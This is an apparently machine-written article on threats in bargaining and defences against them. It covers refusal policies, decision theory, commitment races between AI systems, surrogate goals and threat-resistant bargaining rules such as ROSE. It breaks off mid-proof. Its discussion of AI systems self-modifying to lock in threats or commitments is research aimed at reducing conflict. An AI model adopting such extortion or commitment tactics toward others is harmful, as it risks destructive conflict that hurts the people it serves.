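# Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements and other defences against threats in bargaining, and their use when human values are aggregated

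## Threats, bargaining and the harm of a refused demand

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are methods for making threats less destructive. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have developed them largely for artificial agents, which are programs that negotiate for a person or a company and may face other such programs. The problem is much older than these programs, because anyone with something to lose can be extorted. A victim who gives in loses something, but one who refuses can lose far more if the extortionist carries out the threat.

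*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice, the threatener, tells Bob, the target, that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob may leave, which is what Alice wants. If he stays and she buys the advertisements, she has wasted $100, Bob's business suffers, and neither of them gains anything.

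A threat, as the term is used here, is a conditional announcement of an act that its maker would have no reason to perform except to extract a concession. Carrying out the act would not serve the threatener's interests, either before or after the target refuses. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats from announcements that may only describe the speaker's own incentives, such as a firm saying it will cut its price if a competitor does. Alice gains nothing from the advertisements themselves, but she has an incentive to commit to buying them, because if the threat works she never has to pay for them.

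### A worked example

Suppose the target holds an asset worth 10 to either side. The threatener demands the asset and says that if the target refuses, it will do something that leaves the threatener worse off by 2 and the target worse off by 30. The numbers measure how much each party cares about an outcome, which need not involve money.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat, or drops it after a refusal | 10 | 0 |
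| The target concedes | 0 | 10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener executes the threat | −20 | −2 |

The −20 is the asset, which the target still holds, less the damage of 30.

If the target concedes, it loses an asset worth 10 and the threatener gains it, so no value is wasted. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 30 and the threatener loses 2, with no gain to anyone. A measure against threats can reduce one of these losses while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. For example, a target that never concedes avoids losing the 10, but it loses 30 whenever a threatener carries out the threat anyway.

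A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves no party worse off, and a strict one if it also leaves at least one party better off. Moving from the last row of the table to either of the others is a strict Pareto improvement. Moving between the first two rows, in either direction, is not a Pareto improvement because one side gains and the other loses.

The remaining term, the disagreement point, is the outcome each party gets if bargaining fails, and gains are counted from it. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), a paper on automated negotiation, states the usual requirement that each party must end up with at least its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal. The surplus to share is whatever exceeds those amounts. A threat works by changing the disagreement point. Before the threat, failure to agree leaves the target with 10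 and the threatener with 0, and there is nothing to bargain about. Once the target believes the threat, failure leaves them with −20 and −2. Compared with that outcome, surrendering the asset makes the target 20 better off and the threatener 12 better off, so extortion looks like a profitable trade. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* also notes that the payoffs of extortion have the structure of bargaining over gains from trade, but it says the two differ in other respects, such as what giving in signals to onlookers.

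### How a threat becomes believable

Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and wins it nothing. A target that knows this may ignore the threat. Daniel Ellsberg lectured on this problem in 1959, and the printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), lists four ways around it: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or either appear or be irrational.

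Ellsberg's opening case was a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after a grey-haired woman gave him a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face. *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, sets out the calculation Ellsberg had in mind. The victim's damage is 0 if he resists and nothing follows, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and the blackmailer punishes him. Complying is then better whenever the chance of punishment exceeds 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In the running example, the target compares a certain loss of 10 with a possible loss of 30, so the critical risk is 10/30, or one in three.

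A threatener that has truly bound itself to carry out its threat gains 10 when the target concedes and loses 2 when the target refuses, so on average it benefits from threatening unless targets refuse more than five times in six. If the threatener loses little by carrying out a threat, the threat can therefore be worth making even when it will probably fail, and the target suffers most of the harm when it does.

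A threatener needs a credible commitment, which is a restriction on its own later choices that the other party can see and believes. Schelling gives the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once shown the bet, the seller knows that any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, and can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gets a better price because he has given up his freedom to pay more. Threateners can commit themselves in the same way by staking their reputation, or by delegating to a representative whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further losses. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, expects that such systems may be able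 to make similar commitments by deploying subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can audit.

### Why threats end in execution

If commitments were perfectly visible and each side knew what the other stood to lose, a target facing a sufficiently harmful threat would concede and the threatener would never have to act. We therefore need to explain why threats are ever carried out. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about wars between states in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach it. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

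In the running example, private information causes harm when the two sides judge the odds differently. Suppose the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, but the target thinks there is only a one in five chance that it will. The target then expects to lose 6 by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it refuses and ends up at −20. The threatener can also be wrong. If the target would really lose 8 from the threatened act, not 30, it will refuse even when it is certain the act will follow. Talking does not resolve these disagreements, because a bluffer has reason to say exactly what a committed threatener would say, and a vulnerable target has reason to pretend that it is not vulnerable.

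In the model of military threats in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, greater power leads the coercer to make riskier demands, which are more likely to fail. Against a target with a reputation for resolve, the coercer demands less and is more likely to get it.

Fearon's other mechanism, the commitment problem, arises in extortion when the threatener can't make a binding promise to stop. Paying makes sense only if it brings safety, so a target that expects another demand has less reason to meet this one. Schelling describes a similar problem in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but can't trust him to keep silent. Both want the prisoner to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

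Two parties can also make incompatible commitments. Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer final. If a buyer and seller bargain face to face, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale takes place, although both would have preferred one. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a modern version in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. In the running example, the commitments conflict when the threatener is bound to punish any refusal and the target is bound to refuse any demand. Either might have held back had it seen the other's commitment first, so both have a reason to commit quickly, which is known as a commitment race.

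Full information would not remove the last cause, which is the lack of an agreed standard of fairness. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a game in which two players must choose the same concert or get nothing. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worst, and maximising the product of the two payoffs favours tossing a coin, which yields 3 and 1.5 on average. Each of these principles is defensible, but two systems trained separately on different ones can choose different concerts and get nothing. In the paper's experiments, policies able to switch between norms cooperated more, but some failures remained, because an agent that accommodates others' standards more readily is also easier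 to exploit. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that such breakdowns can occur even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. Greater intelligence may therefore help the parties understand each other without giving them a shared standard of fairness.

A threatener may carry out its threat after a refusal, even though doing so no longer serves any purpose. Schelling saw that both sides want to undo the commitment at this stage. But the threatener needs a way to back down without damaging its reputation, different ways lead to different settlements, and the parties may fail to agree on one in time.

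### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

A threat and an offer can have the same logical form, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that either a robber or a drug company might say "your money or your life", and that from the company it may be a life-saving offer. We can tell the two apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with what would otherwise have happened. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her health, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a holiday package gets no holiday, but he normally wouldn't get one anyway, so the salesman has only made an offer.

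Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate, used the normal or expected course of events, then showed with an example that this phrase is ambiguous. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens (the statistical baseline), but a threat compared with what ought to happen (the moral baseline). Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the two, and the slave would choose the moral one. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so his view seems to imply that a utility threatens customers when it cuts them off for not paying. Alan Wertheimer used only the moral baseline.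 Kiener's *Coercion* reports the opposing camp's objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is acting legitimately but still appears to coerce.

Schelling avoids the moral question by defining a threat in terms of what the threatener would do if no concession were possible. By that test the slave owner, who beats the slave anyway, is not making a threat. This is plainly inadequate as a moral verdict, but it does identify a practical difference. A firm policy of refusal may deter someone who wants only the concession, but it gives someone who wants to inflict the harm no such reason to stop. Nozick's account is limited here in another way, because on his conditions coercion occurs only if the victim complies. It therefore excludes a threat that is refused and carried out, which is the worst outcome in the table.

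The difference becomes pressing when a procedure combines the values of many human groups into one plan that all of them will live under. If the procedure treats the groups as bargainers, as Nash bargaining over values does, it needs a disagreement point, which is what each group gets if there is no agreed plan. Some of the groups may be punitive factions, which value the suffering or punishment of others for its own sake. A faction that accepts other benefits in return for less punishment looks like a threatener collecting a ransom, but if it would have punished anyway, it is closer to Nozick's slave owner. This comparison is an inference, not part of Nozick's argument. A defence designed for agents who bargain with each other may not carry over to such factions.

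### Four defences

The oldest defence is to commit to refusing threats. This aims to prevent the concession, the 10 in the example, and threateners who believe the commitment may not bother to threaten. If one threatens anyway and carries out the threat, the commitment does not reduce the loss of 30. Some bargaining rules also target the concession, by setting the terms of the settlement so that a party gains little or nothing from being able to do harm.

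A surrogate goal addresses the harm done when a threat is carried out. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of driving Bob out of the market, but if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob is unharmed. In the running example, a harmless act that lowers the threatener's payoff by the same 2 would raise the payoff of the target's principal in the worst outcome from −20 to 10, without changing the risk of losing the asset.

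Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without the change. Safe Pareto improvements are also meant to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. For instance, two sides could make the same demands they otherwise would, but agree that if talks break down they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

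## Committing to refuse threats

If a target has a firm reputation for refusing, anyone who wants only a concession has no reason to threaten it. This is the usual argument for never negotiating with extortionists. How well the policy works depends on how many threateners it discourages and on what the remaining ones do.

### What refusal prevents and what it costs

In the running example, a committed threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 2 from a refusal. If the target concedes with probability p, the threatener's average gain is

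10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

This is positive only when p is greater than 1/6, so a target that concedes less than one time in six removes the motive for threatening it.

The threshold depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. If it lost 0.5 instead of 2, the target would have to concede less than one time in 21 to deter the threat. If it lost nothing, any chance of a concession would make the threat worthwhile. The target's loss of 30 doesn't affect the threshold, because the threatener doesn't bear it.

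The threatener decides whether to make a threat based on how likely it thinks the target is to give way. Suppose the target will always refuse, but the threatener thinks there is a one in five chance that it will give way. The threatener then expects to gain 0.4, so it makes the threat, the target refuses, and the target suffers the damage of 30. A target that keeps its policy secret therefore deters nobody and still suffers the full damage when it refuses.

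Some threateners will go ahead whatever the target's policy is. They may have bound themselves before they learned of it, they may not believe it, or they may want to do the harm for its own sake. Let q be their share of all potential threateners, and suppose that the rest threaten only targets that concede. A conceding target loses 10 to every potential threatener it meets. A refusing target loses 30 to each one that goes ahead anyway, for an average of 30q per potential threatener. Refusing therefore loses less than conceding only when q is below 1/3. A refusing target loses 3 on average if q is 0.1, and 15 if q is 0.5.

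Refusing is better for the target only if q is below the size of the demand divided by the size of the damage, so refusal becomes less worthwhile as the threatened harm grows. With damage of 300, it would be better only if fewer than one threatener in 30 was impossible to deter. The calculation also covers only the target. A concession moves 10 from one party to the other and destroys nothing, while an executed threat destroys 32. When q is 0.1, a policy of refusing saves the target 7 on average but destroys 3.2 on average.

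If a target tried to do better by conceding only to threateners that it can't deter, every other threatener would have a reason to bind itself in advance, or to pretend that it had, and q would rise.

### Evidence from ransom policies

Studies of kidnapping disagree about how much a government's refusal to pay ransoms deters kidnappers. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared kidnapping counts over time in three groups of countries that conceded with different frequency. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, examined 1,185 kidnappings of Westerners and found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were taken. They did find that jihadist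 groups freed about four in five of their European captives but only about one in four Americans, whose government refuses to make concessions.

Both studies are observational. Kidnappers who seize whichever foreigner is within reach may not learn the victim's nationality until later, in which case one government's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens, even if concessions in general encourage kidnapping.

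Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, shows a similar pattern. Coveware, a company that handles such cases for victims, reported that 85% of them paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2025 total at a little over $800 million, slightly less than in 2024, although the gangs claimed about half again as many victims. Refusal has probably limited the gangs' income, but it has not stopped the attacks. An attack costs little compared with a ransom, so attacks can be profitable even when few victims pay. And a gang that can't tell in advance who will pay chooses whether to attack based on how victims behave on average, so a company gets little protection from its own policy of refusing.

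### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Refusal looks attractive in advance, but once a committed threatener has made its demand, the target loses 10 by conceding and 30 by refusing. A target that makes its decision at that point will concede, and a threatener that foresees this will make the threat. The target could bind itself beforehand, as threateners do. Some decision theorists argue that a properly designed agent would refuse even without binding itself.

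*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, illustrates the problem with an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has written a computer virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only once confident that the system will pay.

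Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act can't influence. After the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the agent were the kind that refuses, the researcher would never have released the virus.

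Soares and Fallenstein therefore favour choosing a policy, a complete plan for how to respond to each possible observation. "Never pay" is a better policy than "always pay", because the researcher's decision depends on which policy the agent has. Theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps to the policy that looked best at the outset, even after learning that the virus is out.

An agent that follows causal decision theory can also see in advance that it would benefit from being an agent that refuses, and it could reprogram itself to be one. But this fails in a variant that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls retro blackmail, where the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent reasons that changing itself now can't affect a prediction based on the old code, so it doesn't change. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because it expects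 to be blackmailed anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes a formal rule that avoids this result. The two rules can be written side by side:

- Causal: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- Functional: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable and recomputes everything that depends on it. The causal rule sets the agent's physical act. The researcher's earlier prediction doesn't depend on that act, so it stays the same. The functional rule sets the output of the agent's decision procedure. The researcher made the prediction by studying that procedure, so the prediction changes with the output.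 So when the agent considers the output "refuse", it considers a world in which the researcher foresaw a refusal and withheld the virus.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as costless commitment. An agent facing an accurate predictor does what it would have wanted to commit to, without needing an opportunity to commit. The benefit depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the running example, suppose the threatener predicts the target's response correctly with probability a, and makes a threat only when it predicts a concession. A target that refuses is threatened only when the prediction is wrong, so it loses 30(1 − a) on average, while a target that concedes loses 10a. Refusing is better only if a is above 3/4.

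The functional rule remains contested. It needs a graph showing how the world would differ if a decision procedure had a different output, and *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation and experiment. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed that paper for a journal that rejected it, argues that the account is wrong. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that agents following causal decision theory can commit in advance to resist exploitation, so it isn't clear that competition would favour agents that follow the newer theories.

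### What counts as a threat?

An agent that commits to refusing threats must be able to recognise them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI system that rewrites its own goals so that it strongly prefers not to give in to blackmail. If others know about the change, blackmailers will probably leave the system alone. But blackmail is hard to define, and the system may still want to do things that resemble giving in, such as bribing some of its enemies to become allies.

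Schelling's test is to ask what the other party would do if no concession were possible. A landlord would still evict a tenant who couldn't pay, because someone else could rent the flat, so a warning of eviction isn't a threat by this test. A tenant who ignores the warning on principle will lose the flat. The test works well when the other party's interests are plain, but otherwise the target has to guess, and a threatener has a strong incentive to make its threat look like ordinary self-interest.

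A threatener might also try to look like something that doesn't respond to incentives, such as a falling boulder, because refusing to give way to such a thing does nothing to deter it. The reference article *ultimatum game* gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which a farmer would be foolish to reject. It recommends treating a robot that makes extreme demands differently from the field, provided that somebody programmed it that way to win concessions. The target therefore needs to know how the thing it faces came to behave as it does, as well as what it will do.

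The game of Chicken shows that two agents can both refuse threats and still destroy each other. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. The first decides to drive straight on, reasoning that the second's best response is to swerve. The second proposes tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and warns that otherwise there will be a crash. The first driver sees this as a threat, since the second would be hurt in the crash too and mentions it only to change the first driver's mind. The first driver refuses to give in to threats, so keeps driving straight. But the second driver can reason the same way about the first, and so they crash.

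Each driver treats its own course as settled and the other's as an attempt to extract a concession. If one of them had clearly moved first and the other had only reacted, there would be a natural baseline for deciding who was threatening whom. Without an agreed order of moves, the instruction "never give in to threats" doesn't tell either of them what to do. (One bargaining rule, the ROSE value, deals with this by averaging over both orders.)

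### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how the race to commit first affects agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two such agents interact, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

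In this argument, an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning about the other's commitment, even if it commits later in time. It may therefore gain by avoiding information about its opponent and by committing before it has thought the matter through.

Commitments to resist bullying can lead to disaster in the same way as commitments to bully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each finds that it has committed to punishing requests the other considers reasonable.

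Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that even capable systems would need to do to see this coming and choose better commitments. As a group they would benefit from waiting and learning, but each does better by committing before the others. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could make a drastic commitment simply by altering its code, that others could verify the commitment more easily, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is large.

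An updateless agent can take its time and later do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that never considered some other fair way of dividing the gains. But it does not resolve the central conflict, because two updateless agents will each decline to let the other's demand influence their own, since allowing that would weaken their position. They are then playing a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will drive straight on if it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

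*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

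Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy than outright refusal. It applies most directly to the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a division of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both of them with nothing. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer almost nothing. If the responder rejects everything below a fair share, two people whose ideas of fairness differ by a single cent may both walk away empty-handed. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. The policy then works as follows:

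1. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more.
2. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer's average gain is 6 multiplied by slightly less than 5/6, which is slightly less than the $5 that a fair offer would have brought.
3. If the proposer offers $3 and keeps $7, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 5/7, so that the proposer does worse still.

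If the responder accepts the $4 offer 83% of the time, *ultimatum game* calculates that the proposer gets $4.98 on average and the responder $3.32. Together they average $8.30 of the $10, whereas a strict refusal would leave them with nothing. The responder aims only to ensure that nobody profits by asking for more than a fair share, not to punish the proposer, who may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

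Human responders reject low offers much more often than this. The table compares the policy's upper limits with acceptance rates from one set of experiments that the article reports.

| Offer to responder | Policy: accept with probability just under | People who accept | Proposer's average gain against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
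| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

The proposer can use the same method against an unreasonable responder. If a robot rejects anything below $9, the proposer can offer $9 with at most 55% probability, so that nobody gains by building such a robot.

This reply to commitment races is attractive because the responder's behaviour doesn't depend on when the proposer made its commitment. A proposer that rushes to lock in a 60/40 split still gets slightly less than it would have got by offering 50/50. The policy preserves most of the value when two parties disagree moderately over a shared gain, but very little in cases of pure extortion, where one party has no claim to a gain. In the running example, the threatener's fair share is nothing, so the target can concede only with a probability just under 1/6. Against a threatener that goes ahead anyway, the target loses about 26.7 on average, compared with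 30 if it always refuses.

The other side must also be able to tell that the refusals follow the announced odds. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of an employee using the method at work. He told his boss that he would stay with a probability of 100% after a top rating, 90% after an average one, and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private, and stayed. He had offered a cryptographic check on the roll, which his employer thought unnecessary, but parties who trust each other less would need one.

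Nobody has derived the policy from a formal theory of rational choice. It also allows some waste by design, since a refused offer leaves both sides with nothing. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give the parties no incentive to lie about their preferences.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that whoever commits first still has the advantage. If a proposer fixes its offer before learning the responder's odds, the responder must choose between accepting a poor offer and risking getting nothing. DiGiovanni develops this objection, arguing that the policy prevents conflict if almost everyone adopts it or if the other side adjusts its demands in response. But the proposer may refuse to adjust, just as the responder has, because it believes most responders will give way. DiGiovanni still expects extreme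 demands to be unusual, because fewer agents will accept them, but he says this depends on how common different kinds of agents are, which nobody can settle by reasoning about a single game.

### Punishment for refusing

Threateners lose income when targets learn to refuse, so they may try to stop the practice from spreading. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls a measure "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats less attractive to threateners. Commitments to refuse are threatener-hostile, as is caring about punishing extortionists for its own sake. Such measures give threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts them. They would have to harm something the target really values, since nothing else could deter it from adopting the measure. A policy meant to discourage threateners might therefore increase q, the share who carry out their threats regardless.

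Baumann doesn't think this objection is decisive, and thinks commitments to refuse may still be valuable. He suggests that a target might first adopt a surrogate goal, so that any punishment for later refusals would be harmless.

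## Bargaining rules that give no credit for the power to destroy

A commitment to refuse threats works only if the threatener believes it in time. The parties could instead agree in advance to divide their gains by a rule that gives neither side a larger share for its power to do harm. If both sides expect to settle by such a rule, neither has a reason to prepare a threat. The best-known rules for parties that can hurt each other encourage threats, because they give a party a larger share the more harm it could do.

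### How the standard rules reward threats

The mathematician Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe how his model works when the parties can pay each other:

1. Each party declares a threat, to be carried out if negotiations break down. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
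2. The parties coordinate on whatever actions produce the largest total, s, and share the gain over the disagreement point equally.

If the disagreement point gives the parties π₁ and π₂, the first party ends up with

π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂)

Only the difference between π₁ and π₂ matters, so each party chooses the threat that puts it furthest ahead of the other. A threat improves a party's position whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more.

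In the running example, the total is 10, the value of the asset. Without a threat, the formula gives the threatener 5 − 5 = 0. The threat changes the disagreement payoffs to −20 for the target and −2 for the threatener. The threatener's share is then 5 + 9 = 14 and the target's is −4, so the target hands over the asset and pays another 4. If the threatened damage were 300 instead of 30, the threatener would get 149. Each extra unit of threatened damage raises the threatener's share by half a unit, even though nobody carries out the threat.

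Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that several rival solutions agree with Nash's when the parties can make side payments. They put the common answer in a simple form, which they called the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. If A and B are the two parties' payoffs, any game splits into two parts:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

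The CoCo value splits a game into two parts and adds up what each party would get from them. In the first part, the parties have identical interests, and each gets half of the largest total. In the second, one side's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to outdo the other.

Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport and a beach. Their best joint plan earns 40 for the first and 200 for the second. The second seller has the advantage in the imaginary contest, which shifts 25 from the first seller's half of the total to the second's. The CoCo value therefore gives 95 to the first seller and 145 to the second, so the second pays the first 55. This looks reasonable, since the worst these sellers can do is take each other's customers.

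The same formula rewards the mere ability to destroy. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, the second party chooses between two outcomes, one worth 1 to the first party and 5 to the second, the other worth 2 and 4. The first party then acquires the option of reducing both payoffs to 0. The first party would be worse off if it used this option, but having it raises the value the formula assigns to that party from 1 to 3. If using the option also lowered the first party's payoff to -1, the assigned value would be 2.5.

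Kohlberg and Neyman want to know what a position is worth to someone willing to exploit it, so they have to count threats. In an earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), they considered a regulator whose approval many producers need. The regulator's position is worth about 25% of the producers' total output. If blocking approval would also harm the regulator, for example through the risk of prison, and that harm equals a fraction c of the lost output, the position's value falls to (1 − c)² times that 25%, or about 6% of output when c is one half. These figures estimate how tempting it is to demand bribes. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the same measure of threat power to games that pass through a series of situations.

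A rule that measures extortion well can still be a bad rule to adopt. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor points out that agents who settle by the CoCo value have an incentive to invent worse and worse ways to hurt each other. If one agent acquires an option that makes no difference to it but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500.

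### The axiom that has to go

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. When both sides have full information, there are five:

- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
- Removing one of a party's actions never increases its share.
- A party that does better than the other in every outcome gets at least as large a share.
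- Removing a redundant action, one that some mixture of other actions can reproduce, changes nothing.

Any rule that gives less weight to threats must break at least one of these. Diffractor gives up the third and uses the game of Chicken to show why it should fail. Suppose each driver gets 1 if both swerve and loses 10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. If the first driver's car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, and the first driver gets 2. Adding a steering wheel gives the first driver another action, but the opponent can now ask for an equal split of 1 each.

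The CoCo value gives each driver a payoff of 1 even when the first car can't swerve. The second driver could threaten to crash into it, and since the crash would hurt both equally, this threat cancels the first driver's advantage. The CoCo value counts the threat even though nobody who had to play the game would choose to carry it out.

Diffractor first proposed replacing the disagreement point with a correlated equilibrium. This is a plan, possibly guided by a shared signal such as a coin toss, in which each party does best by playing its part as long as the others do. The change would exclude harm that a party chooses only to influence the bargaining. But most games have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to pick one. With more than two parties, it is also unclear whether those outside a coalition would cooperate or fight among themselves.

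A commenter on the post disagreed that such threats are unbelievable. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance could choose to do harm if talks fail, provided that this policy gets it more in the end. This is a good objection to the hope that rational agents will ignore threats. A rule for dividing gains can remove the incentive to threaten only among parties that have adopted it.

### When only one side can act

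Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It is easiest to see when Bob chooses an action and Alice can do nothing except pay him. (Here Bob is the one who can do harm.) Writing U₁ for Alice's payoff and U₂ for Bob's, the rule is:

- Bob gets max U₂
- Alice gets max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂

Alice asks Bob to take the action that is best for the two of them together and pays him just enough to leave him as well off as his favourite action would.

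Suppose that one of Bob's actions gives Alice 0 and Bob 4, while the other gives Alice 10 and Bob 2. Left alone, he takes the first. Under ROSE, Alice pays him 2 (and perhaps a cent more) to take the second, and they end up with 8 and 4. Under CoCo, each starts with 6, half of the 12 that the second action produces. In the imaginary fight Bob takes his first action, which puts him 4 ahead, so half of that lead, 2, moves from Alice to Bob and they end up with 4 and 8.

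Now give Bob a third action, which costs Alice 100 and is worth 0 to him.

| Bob's actions | ROSE: Alice, Bob | CoCo: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The original two | 8, 4 | 4, 8 |
| The original two and the harmful one | 8, 4 | −44, 56 |

Alice must now pay 54 under CoCo. She ends up much worse off than if she and Bob had never bargained, because he would then have taken his favourite action and left her with 0. The ROSE outcome doesn't change, because the harmful action is neither Bob's favourite nor the best for the pair.

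A simpler rule might seem to do as well. The parties could treat Bob's favourite action as the disagreement point and split the gain from there equally. In the example this gives 4 and 8, and the harmful action makes no difference as long as Bob prefers another. But suppose the harmful action is worth 3.99 to Bob, and then his taste shifts slightly so that it is worth 4.01. It becomes his favourite, the disagreement point falls to −100 for Alice, and the split jumps from 4 and 8 to about −46 and 58. Under ROSE the same shift moves one cent, to 7.99 and 4.01. (Alice does still pay for whatever enjoyment Bob gets from the harm.)

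For this one-sided case, Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.
- Redundant actions change nothing.
- The parties waste nothing.
- Bob never loses by having more actions.
- Giving Bob a costless power to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

The proof builds up Bob's real choices from a simpler game. With the numbers above, it goes as follows:

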